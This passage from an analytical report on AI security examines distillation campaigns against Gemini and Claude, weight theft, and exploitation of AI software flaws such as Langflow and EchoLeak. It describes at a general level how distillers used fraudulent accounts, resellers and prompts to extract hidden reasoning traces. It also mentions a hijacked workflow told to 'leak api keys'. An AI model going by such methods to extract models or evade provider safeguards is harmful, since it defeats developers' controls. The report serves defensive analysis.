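There are good reasons to think d is low for state theft. Copying the weights doesn't remove them from the developer's systems and, unlike LLMjacking, doesn't add to its bill. A developer that discovers the theft may keep quiet, as other large victims do, and a government that learns of it by spying on the thieves may stay silent to protect its source. RAND included a few advanced state methods in its list because several experts said attackers had used them, although the evidence was not public. Google found Ding's earlier uploads after he appeared at an investor conference, and a spy would have no reason to attend one.

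Terabytes of outgoing data can trigger an alarm, and the chips and staff needed to run a stolen model would also make the theft harder to hide. The US government has also been willing to accuse China publicly. It presented Ding's conviction as a victory against Chinese espionage, and eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* reports that the White House, in an April 2026 memo, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling US models on an industrial scale. The government might well want to publicize proof that China had stolen a model outright.

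If a company sold a product based on stolen weights, the original developer would also have a chance to recognize its model, which it would not have if an intelligence agency ran the model only for its own analysts. The lack of a public case is therefore stronger evidence against commercial use of stolen weights than against espionage.

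## Copying a model by querying it

A rival that can't get a model's weights can still distill the model by training its own model on the original's outputs. In February 2026, three US developers reported attempts to do this, and two of them named the companies they suspected. These accounts contain more detail than anything public about stolen weights, but outsiders can't check the logs behind them.

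### How answers become training data

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) explains that distillation today often means using one model, the teacher, to write training examples for another, the student. For example, a developer that wants its model to get better at repairing software might send the teacher 100,000 pieces of faulty code and save the replies. The developer then runs the repaired code, throws away the replies that don't work and fine-tunes the student to imitate the rest.

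A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training reinforces what scores well. The teacher can write the tasks or score the attempts. Its reasoning traces, the working it writes before an answer, are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Google normally shows users only a summary of these traces, so distillers try to make the model reveal them in full.

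Developers routinely distill their own models. Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models and offers distillation to its cloud customers. Academics also distill commercial models for research, which most people in the field accept as long as the result doesn't compete with the original.

Distillation works best for skills the distiller knows to ask about. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times from November 2026, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues warned that a student model may pick up its teacher's style without its ability. According to AI-assisted notes by ziyunli, they found that the student barely caught up with the teacher on tasks unlike its training examples. The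 notes also cite a 2025 experiment in which training on reasoning with wrong intermediate steps reduced performance by only about 3%, as long as the reasoning kept its step-by-step structure. If that holds generally, a distiller who can only guess at a model's hidden reasoning may still get most of the benefit of training on it.

Distillation gives an attacker only text to train on, while stealing the weights gives them all of the model's abilities, including those they never thought to test. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't be used to steal an entire model.

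### What Google and OpenAI reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that instructed Gemini to write its thinking in the user's language, apparently to make it output its full reasoning. Google inferred from the range of questions that the goal was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

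Google attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming a company or a country. It also said that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracks. Its account therefore gives no evidence that a state directed the attempts.

In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party services that hid where requests came from. The News International quotes OpenAI as also saying in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. OpenAI inferred that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US developers' work and, according to Taipei Times (2026), that it wanted the outputs to train the next version of its R1 model. The evidence OpenAI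 described points to DeepSeek employees but does not show that a government instructed them. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account by a developer. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

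| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Published basis for naming the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool use and computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and rewording politically sensitive replies | Metadata that led to specific researchers |

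DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for almost 80%.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, which made the distillation requests harder to pick out. Many would look ordinary on their own, but Anthropic identified the campaigns partly by finding tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt.

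The strongest evidence that a campaign was meant to copy a model concerns MiniMax. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A business that uses Claude for its own work might also switch quickly, but it would be less likely to send large numbers of near-identical prompts.

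Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions and said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. It published no metadata that would let an outsider check the attributions. Nothing in its account shows that the Chinese government ordered the campaigns. DeepSeek's requests for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders fit a Chinese company's need to satisfy censors, which it would have whether or not the government told it to distill Claude. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

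### Accusations by the US government

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, signed the April 23 memo on industrial-scale distillation. He described the foreign entities involved as "principally based in China", which doesn't mean that China's government directed them. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the entities as "cracking into" US networks, although distillation requires no break-in. It also reported that Kratsios conceded the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. According to ASIS International, he warned that the copies could appear to match the originals on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

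The memo promised to share information with US developers and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it announced no sanctions. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to publish a list of companies that distill US models without permission. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would allow but not require the president to sanction these companies. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

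The dispute sharpened in July, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access. According to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, Moonshot attributed K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. Both claims could be partly true, since a company can design a new architecture and train it on distilled data.

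On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they said the six had extracted billions of tokens from US models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Knowing about a campaign is much less than directing one, since a government could learn of it from the news.

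Some details of the advisory also raise doubts about how carefully the agencies sorted their evidence, though they don't show that the main accusation is wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled US models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 would still fall outside their dates. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. They also report that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development, which may break Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation.

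Reuters found better evidence of official support when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents show Chinese researchers using US models to produce answers and code for training, and companies building software to automate the work. They also show that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories. But companies can also distill models whose developers allow it, so this encouragement doesn't show that officials chose Claude as a target or approved fraudulent accounts.

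### Breach of contract or theft

Distillation is not illegal in itself. The distiller copies no files and receives only the text that the provider's system sends in reply to requests. Toner describes the distillation that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic found as a breach of their terms of service, a contractual violation, but Google calls it a form of intellectual property theft.

A developer might have a stronger legal case if the distiller obtained something secret. Toner suggests that distillation could count as improperly acquiring trade secrets, to the extent that it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. This argument seems more persuasive for reasoning traces, which Google deliberately withholds, than for answers it would give any customer. Separately, using a false identity to get access may be unlawful even if training on the answers is not.

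The US government makes a similar distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials accept small-scale or authorized distillation but treat it as theft when a company does it at scale through fraudulent accounts, evasion or breaches of terms. China's commerce ministry says the accusations lack a factual or legal basis. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators, at a July meeting with US officials, said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

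Critics also accuse the developers of double standards. Toner notes that leading models learn from trillions of words, much of it scraped from the internet. The developers now object when others train on their models' output. A doctoral student in Hong Kong made this complaint after Anthropic's safeguards, by his account, cut off his sessions and moved him to an older model. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026) reports that he was using a different, open model to write training examples and Claude only to manage the work. Anthropic had not commented, so it is unclear whether the safeguards flagged him by mistake.

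China's commerce ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. But many Chinese developers publish their weights under permissive licences, so distilling those models may not break any rules.

Anthropic says it objects to how these companies got access and what they might do with the result. In its post, it accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, but argues that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that foreign developers could pass the abilities on to armed forces and intelligence services. This responds to the charge that Anthropic is attacking a standard technique, but Anthropic doesn't discuss in the post where it got its own training data.

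The accusers also have something to gain. US companies are increasingly choosing cheaper Chinese models, and restrictions on those models would help US developers. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and cited the distillation campaigns to argue for them. It said Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from US models, and that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. The provider's chips produce the answers, so the distiller needs its own chips mainly to train on those answers. A Fudan University commentary describes the accusations as part of a new round of technology controls.

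Anthropic's interests are a good reason to have its logs checked independently, but they don't show that the logs are false. The developers also haven't always made the most damaging claim they could. When Bloomberg asked OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman in July whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT systems, he said it was too early to tell.

### What the answers cost

Anthropic published neither the length of the exchanges nor what the accounts paid for them, so their cost is a rough guess. Suppose each answer had 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens. Then 16 million answers would cost

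16,000,000 × 2,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480,000

The prompts would cost extra. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, as they might with long reasoning, the total would be $2.4 million. The real bill could be lower, because the US agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them. At 2,000 tokens an answer, the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax would cost $390,000, and the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek would cost $4,500.

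Toner puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The $480,000 is about 0.6% of the $78 million reported for GPT-4, and about 9% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. The US agencies call the $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. But if DeepSeek paid prices like these, adding the 150,000 exchanges would hardly change the figure. The agencies must be referring either to much more data than Anthropic counted or to the cost of producing the data independently.

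Training costs are an imperfect comparison because a distiller still has to train a model after buying the answers. A more useful comparison is the cost of getting the same data from people. At three cents each, as in the example, 16 million answers cost $480,000. If an expert earning a hypothetical $30 an hour needed ten minutes to write each one, they would cost $80 million. No company would order that many from experts, and experts can supply knowledge that the teacher lacks, but the gap explains why distillation is tempting even to a company that could afford experts.

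Defences can make copying harder without blocking every request. The US agencies suggest giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. The distiller then pays for bad data and has to find it before training. But a researcher flagged by mistake could get worse results without knowing why.

Such measures appear to have raised the price. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* cites interviews with Chinese researchers who say that data they once got in one attempt can now take ten. If a distiller paid for all ten, the 16 million usable answers would cost $4.8 million, plus the work of checking them, which is still far below $80 million. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are nevertheless hiring experts to write questions and training data, perhaps because they can no longer get some of what they want from US models at any price.

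The expected penalty K in the profit formula has been small. A company that loses an account can get another from a reseller. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the US had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Being listed restricts a company's access to US technology, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to use the list this way in July. The White House had also held off on listing DeepSeek for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

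### How much ability the copying supplied

The US agencies say distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers have kept close behind US ones. She also credits their own innovation and points to other ways of acquiring US secrets. She gave this opinion in April, before the agencies' advisory and the accusation about Kimi K3.

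The 'amount of data alone doesn't show how much the copied answers help in training. The 16 million answers in the cost example contain 32 billion tokens, a tiny part of a collection of several trillion words. But developers use far smaller, carefully chosen sets in the later stages of training, where coding and reasoning examples help most.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart reported that Kimi K3 performed significantly below other leading models on cybersecurity tasks. This suggests that Moonshot had not copied everything a frontier model can do. The results don't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude, because K3 could also have learned from another model or from Moonshot's own data.

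The only figure for the overall benefit is third-hand. CafeF, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek researchers expected the US lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine if distillation became impossible. By that estimate, distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months. That time would matter a great deal commercially, since a model can lose its customers to a newer one in weeks, but the estimate also implies that the companies could build similar models without distillation.

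The new defences offer a rough test of that estimate. By October, Anthropic claimed that unauthorized distillation was taking 90% to 99% less data from Claude. The company can only count what it detects, so some of the fall could come from distillers hiding better. But *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, suggests that the safeguards had some effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards.

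Z.AI did release another model, GLM-5.4, in the same week. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI claims a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, that would be evidence the company can make progress through its own engineering, although the model could also have benefited from data Z.AI collected before the safeguards improved.

A developer could measure the effect of the distilled data directly by training the same model with and without it. Outsiders will have to rely on release dates, but chip restrictions could now also explain a delay. On 19 November, a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Reuters' source expected it to delay GLM-5.5 further, into 2027.

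## How many known vulnerabilities are exploited, and how quickly

Attacks on the software around a model often appear in catalogues of software flaws, but distillation campaigns don't, because they use the model through its ordinary interface. The catalogues cover all kinds of software, so they can also show whether AI products are unusual in having so many flaws that nobody seems to exploit.

### The exploited share of all flaws

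A CVE number identifies one published flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the KEV catalogue of CVEs that attackers are known to have exploited. In a notice republished by Cal Poly (2026), CISA calls it a "living list" of flaws that carry significant risk to the federal government. Federal civilian agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days, whereas KEV records past attacks. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes a score for each CVE. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of an attempt against anyone, so it doesn't measure the risk to a particular company. The scores come from a model trained on past attacks, so they may be less reliable for new kinds of product.

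CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, 245 of them added that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). IBM's database already had 260,473 vulnerabilities two years earlier, so KEV covers less than 0.6% of known flaws. But CISA only launched KEV in November 2021, so it probably leaves out many flaws that attackers had stopped using by then.

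Security companies keep longer lists. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws that VulnCheck first learned in the first half of 2026 had been exploited. That equals 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period, which implies about 35,000 CVEs. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives much lower figures for the same six months.

| Who counted | Newly exploited flaws, first half of 2026 | Flaws published | Ratio |
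| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulnCheck | 495 | About 35,000 | 1.4% |
| Flashpoint | 239 | 21,667 | 1.1% |
| CISA, according to Flashpoint | 82 | 21,667 | 0.4% |

The figure of 82 for CISA looks too low. An individual's online tracker, *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), put KEV at 1,590 entries on 10 May, which would mean CISA had added 106 in a little over four months. Flashpoint may have left out older flaws that CISA added late.

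These ratios also don't measure the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the newly exploited flaws are years old. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, or about 0.6%, within 31 days. That share will rise as attackers exploit more of them.

VulnCheck's ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, almost twice as high as it is now. It fell because people are publishing flaws faster, not because attackers are less active. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of CVEs grew by 45% and the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%.

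A company can face a high risk even if attackers use only a small share of known flaws. If its software has 200 known flaws and attackers somewhere use 1% of them, two of its flaws are in use by attackers. IBM cites data from 2023 in which 92% of customers of Red Hat, a Linux supplier, had at least one flaw with a known exploit.

### Exploit code and its use

IBM's 2024 report says that 84,245 of the vulnerabilities in its database, or 32%, had "weaponized exploits". This much higher figure counts flaws for which attack code exists, whether or not anyone has used it against a real target, so it is not the share exploited. It also covers all years since 1988, not only 2023. IBM's total is about 57 times the number of entries in KEV at the end of 2025.

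Flashpoint's data show the same gap over a shorter period. Of the flaws it collected in the first half of 2026, about 4,100 (19%) had public or working exploit code. Flashpoint saw attackers use 239 flaws. Even if all 239 had such code, about 94% of the flaws with code would have gone unused.

VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs numbered in 2025. It links much of the growth in exploits to code written by AI, some of which is misleading or fails to run. Counting exploits without testing them therefore overstates how many flaws have working exploits.

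### AI products among the exploited flaws

Garrity counts 28 flaws in AI products among the 495, or 5.7%. The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), lists Langflow, LiteLLM, Ollama, Ray and OpenClaw among the affected products, but no hosted assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot. It also lists n8n, which people use to automate many kinds of office work, so a stricter definition of an AI product would give a lower count. VulnCheck doesn't say how many CVEs AI products had in total, so readers can't tell from its data whether attackers exploit a larger share of flaws in AI products than in other software.

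CISA's catalogue had at least eight entries for AI software by early September 2026. Six were for Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen. CISA listed a flaw in LiteLLM in May, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that it added another in September. The September additions also covered Starlette, a web-service component that many AI servers use but that isn't specific to AI.

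Neither product is close to being on every company's servers. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors. That is below IBM's 50% threshold, even though Wiz's customers may use more AI software than most companies.

Much of what researchers know about the timing of attacks on AI software comes from Langflow.

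| Langflow flaw | What it allows | Reported attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-3248 | Running code without logging in | CISA warned of attacks in May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Running code without logging in | First attempt seen about 20 hours after publication |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Running another user's AI workflow | Seen on 25 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Running code without logging in | Fixed in July 2026 and in KEV by 5 August |
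| CVE-2026-33497 | Reading files, including the key that signs logins | First attempt seen on 19 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Running code without logging in | Reported on 1 September 2026 |

*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks on the last of these vulnerabilities. The person who discovered CVE-2026-33017 was studying Langflow's fix for CVE-2025-3248 when they found the same kind of mistake in another part of the program. A fix can therefore help people find the next flaw. Help Net Security notes that attackers could have found the flaw the same way, but considers this less likely.

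### Langflow and EchoLeak

The 20-hour figure comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Langflow's developers published a detailed advisory on the evening of 17 March, and Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers within hours. The first attempted attack came the next afternoon, although no exploit code was public. About five hours later, an attacker copied the decoy's settings, where a real server would keep its passwords and API keys.

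Sysdig couldn't have seen attacks on other servers before its decoys were running, so the true delay may have been shorter. Over 48 hours, the attempts came from only six addresses. Four of these sent identical code and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so only two people or groups may have been behind them.

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a very different history. The two cases differ in several ways, each of which could affect whether attacks happen or whether they become known.

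| | Langflow CVE-2026-33017 | EchoLeak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the software | Each user, often on an open server | Microsoft |
| Who installs the fix | Each user | Microsoft, for every customer |
| Fixed everywhere when the CVE appeared | No | Yes |
| How an attacker reaches it | By scanning the internet | By emailing a chosen company |
| Who can watch for attacks | Anyone with a decoy | Mainly Microsoft and its customers |
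| Reported attacks | Within a day | None known |

The most important difference is probably that many servers were still vulnerable when Langflow's advisory came out, while EchoLeak no longer worked by the time its CVE was published. Sysdig says organizations take a median of about 20 days to install patches, so an attacker who can build an exploit in one day has almost three weeks in which about half of organizations are still vulnerable.

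But two cases can't show how much each difference matters. Langflow servers are also easier to find and observe. A better comparison would use a product that companies can either run themselves or buy as a hosted service, so that the flaw is the same in both.

### What the catalogues miss

Catalogues of exploited flaws leave out many attacks because the attackers didn't exploit a flaw. Four of the seven confirmed cases described earlier began with stolen keys, tokens or passwords, which don't receive CVE numbers. Supply-chain attacks only sometimes receive them. The compromise of the Trivy scanner, which probably led to the backdoored LiteLLM packages, got a CVE so that security teams could track its effects. A customer's careless settings or an agent with too much authority may never get one.

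OWASP's incident lists include attacks without a CVE. Its first round-up of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April, and a later one has six selected cases from April to June. OWASP says the first list isn't exhaustive, so the share of its entries with a CVE would mainly reflect the editors' choices. The lists also include attacks in which AI was only a tool. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one of these, a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to help find and exploit weaknesses.

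CISA may not add a flaw to its KEV catalog even when the flaw has a CVE and attackers are using it. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable software as decoys. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against these decoys, and only 12 of the 61 were in the KEV. Two of the missing flaws were in Langflow, and attackers had used them to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners.

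*CVE-2026-33497* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, reports that 275 addresses tried to exploit this Langflow flaw between 19 and 31 August, but the flaw wasn't in CISA's KEV catalog on 27 August. CISA may have added it later, and may also require stronger evidence than an attempt on a decoy.

No list of exploited flaws is complete. GCVE's website *kev catalogs* compares five catalogues that together have 2,518 entries, over 900 more than CISA's had in May. VulnCheck credits 79 sources with being the first to report at least one of the 495 flaws it lists, and CISA was first for only 19.

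The number of flaws known to be exploited therefore depends on who is looking for them. Garrity notes that it rose sharply from 2024, as several companies began assigning CVEs on a large scale to flaws in plug-ins for the website software WordPress. VulnCheck's own decoys recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 AI flaws, so if it and others set up more AI decoys, they will probably find more exploited flaws even if attackers behave as before.

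Counting flaws in AI products may also become harder. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity and affected products to CVE records. Since 15 April 2026, it has prioritized exploited flaws and flaws in critical software or software used by the federal government, and given all others the lowest priority, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. NIST made the change after CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. A flaw in a small AI framework could now go a long time without the details needed to find it and count it as an AI flaw.

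### Six explanations for unused flaws

People who study attacks have several explanations for why so many flaws go unused. More than one can apply to the same flaw, but each predicts something the others don't.

| Explanation | What would distinguish it |
| --- | --- |
| Older methods pay better | Attackers start using the flaw soon after their usual method stops working |
| The attack is unreliable | Logs show many attempts and few successes |
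| The provider fixes the flaw first | Attackers exploit it in copies that users run themselves but not in the hosted service |
| There is little worth taking | Attackers leave an empty server but stay on an identical one that holds valuable keys |
| Attacks go unseen | A search of old logs finds attacks that nobody had reported |
| Nobody has built the tools | Attempts from many addresses begin soon after a tool comes out |

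IBM's incident data support the idea that attackers prefer older methods. In 2023, attackers got in through valid accounts in 30% of the incidents IBM handled, and such attacks had increased by 71% in a year. The number of new zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) fell by 72% to 172. IBM thinks attackers had found cheaper ways to break in.

An attacker that Sysdig observed in June 2026 behaved much like the work-averse attacker in Allodi's model. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the attacker put sustained effort into CVE-2026-33017, which was already three months old, and sent only two requests using the newer flaw, CVE-2026-55255. On a server with a single user, the newer flaw offered nothing that the older one didn't. The attacker still used it to run other people's AI workflows with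 the instruction to "leak api keys". If adding a flaw takes two requests, even attackers who prefer older methods will soon use it.

The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes another campaign, in which an attacker apparently based in Zhuhai, China, used an AI agent running on DeepSeek's model. The agent first tried CVE-2026-33017, but the targets' restrictive settings blocked the exploit, so it looked for other flaws, including some in n8n. This supports the prediction in the first row of the table, although it is one campaign and the agent was already trying to exploit software flaws.

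The same failure also supports the explanation that attacks are unreliable, since an exploit that works on one server can fail on another with different settings. Prompt injection seems even less predictable, given the low success rate of text planted on real web pages.

Rapid7 (2026) found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier. Attackers may prefer such flaws because they don't have to wait for someone to make a mistake. Testing this would require knowing how common these flaws are among those that attackers ignore. Rapid7 also reports that disclosures of flaws with no login check rose by 247%, so attackers may have had more of them to choose from. EchoLeak also required no click, so a need for user action can't explain why it went unused.

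The provider's fix explains why nobody used EchoLeak after its CVE appeared. It doesn't explain why nobody used it in the months between Aim Labs' discovery and the fix, when customers depended on nobody else finding the flaw. This kind of secrecy often fails. In 2025, about 29% of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. Among flaws used in ransomware attacks, 56.4% were first identified through such early exploitation.

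Attackers may ignore flaws in small or experimental products because those products hold nothing worth taking. That doesn't explain EchoLeak well, because a company's email and files can be very valuable. It also doesn't fit Langflow, whose servers often hold keys to AI services, cloud accounts and databases. Even a server that only runs a free model may be worth attacking. Trend Micro (2026) warns that exploits for Ollama, or for ChromaDB, a database that AI applications use, could give an attacker the whole machine, not just the model.

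Attacks are easier to miss on some products than on others. Dozens of organizations watch for attacks on internet-facing software, so they would probably notice mass exploitation of Langflow, even if CISA took a while to list it. Very few people can see what happens inside a hosted assistant. Microsoft said it had no evidence of attacks using EchoLeak, but outsiders can't judge how much that means unless Microsoft publishes how it searched its logs and how far back they go.

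The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of tools holds attackers back. For CVE-2026-33497, anyone could copy a one-line exploit from the advisory, and on 13 July someone added a test for the flaw to Nuclei, a popular scanning program. CrowdSec began looking for attacks on 3 August and saw none until 19 August, but then saw attacks from 275 IP addresses in 13 days. The delay suggests that a public tool doesn't immediately lead to attacks. However, the attackers who used CVE-2026-33017 wrote their own tool in less than a day instead of waiting for a public one.

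A lack of tools also can't generally explain why flaws go unused, because thousands of flaws have exploit code that nobody is known to have used in an attack. It may still matter for prompt injection, where Google found that attackers hadn't adopted published techniques at scale. To steal data through many companies' assistants, a thief needs a malicious prompt and a way to deliver it, collect the results and find out which attempts worked.

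Attackers leave known vulnerabilities in internet-facing servers unexploited more because returns are low and easier methods exist than because they lack tools. For hosted assistants, we can't tell from the available evidence whether providers prevented attacks or nobody noticed them.

### Whether AI is shortening the delay

If AI helps attackers write exploits, they should need less time to turn a published flaw into an attack. Garrity reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

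| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days, including those exploited before publication, hardly changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in 2026. The median fell because a larger share of the remaining attacks came within a year.

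There were 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months, so attackers had many more recent flaws to choose from. That would lower the typical age of a newly exploited flaw even if attackers took just as long to exploit each one.

The row for 1–31 days best fits the idea that attackers are writing exploits faster. They exploited almost as many flaws 1–31 days after publication in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025, and one would expect exploits written from advisories with AI to appear in this window. But the share of flaws exploited in this window rose by about as much as the share exploited on or before publication fell. If organizations had started publishing CVEs a few days sooner, some attacks would move from the first row to the second even if attackers' timing hadn't changed.

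Sysdig reports a much steeper trend from a project called the Zero Day Clock, which tracks more than 83,000 CVEs. By its measure, the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, part of that fall is an illusion, because flaws from 2018 have had more time than those from 2024 for late first attacks to raise the median. VulnCheck's median of 80 days is so much longer partly because it includes attacks on old flaws.

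The attackers who targeted Langflow within 20 hours wouldn't have needed AI either. The advisory described the flaw in detail and a single request was enough to exploit it, so a skilled person could have written the exploit in an afternoon. Sysdig reports no evidence about whether the attackers used a model.

There is better evidence that AI saves attackers time on other work. Unit 42 says the attacker who used DeepSeek's model tried to exploit more than 460 targets through a mix of AI and manual work, and that the system did hundreds of hours' worth of target selection in minutes. The campaign used flaws that were already public, so it is clearer evidence that AI speeds up choosing targets than that it speeds up writing new exploits. OWASP compared AI agents working alone with AI guided by people in attacks on live targets. Attackers needed less expertise with either approach, but they still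 needed some. The agents working alone often produced noisy, repetitive activity, which defenders may find easier to notice.

AI also finds flaws, which could lead attackers to exploit more of them. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited than others. With only 14 cases, the rate is uncertain, and many of these flaws are so new that attackers have had little time to use them.

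Garrity is particularly critical of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but he could trace only 126 published CVEs to the project, one of which attackers had exploited. He thinks the danger from AI-discovered flaws has been overhyped. His figures show that the project hasn't yet led to many known attacks. But attackers can't learn from unpublished advisories, so we don't yet know whether they will exploit the other findings as developers disclose them.

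## Surveys and official assessments

Companies may know about attacks on their AI systems that never show up in a catalogue, a decoy's logs or a court case. Surveys collect reports from the companies themselves, but the results for 2025 range from 13% of organizations to nearly all of them, largely because the surveys measured different things.

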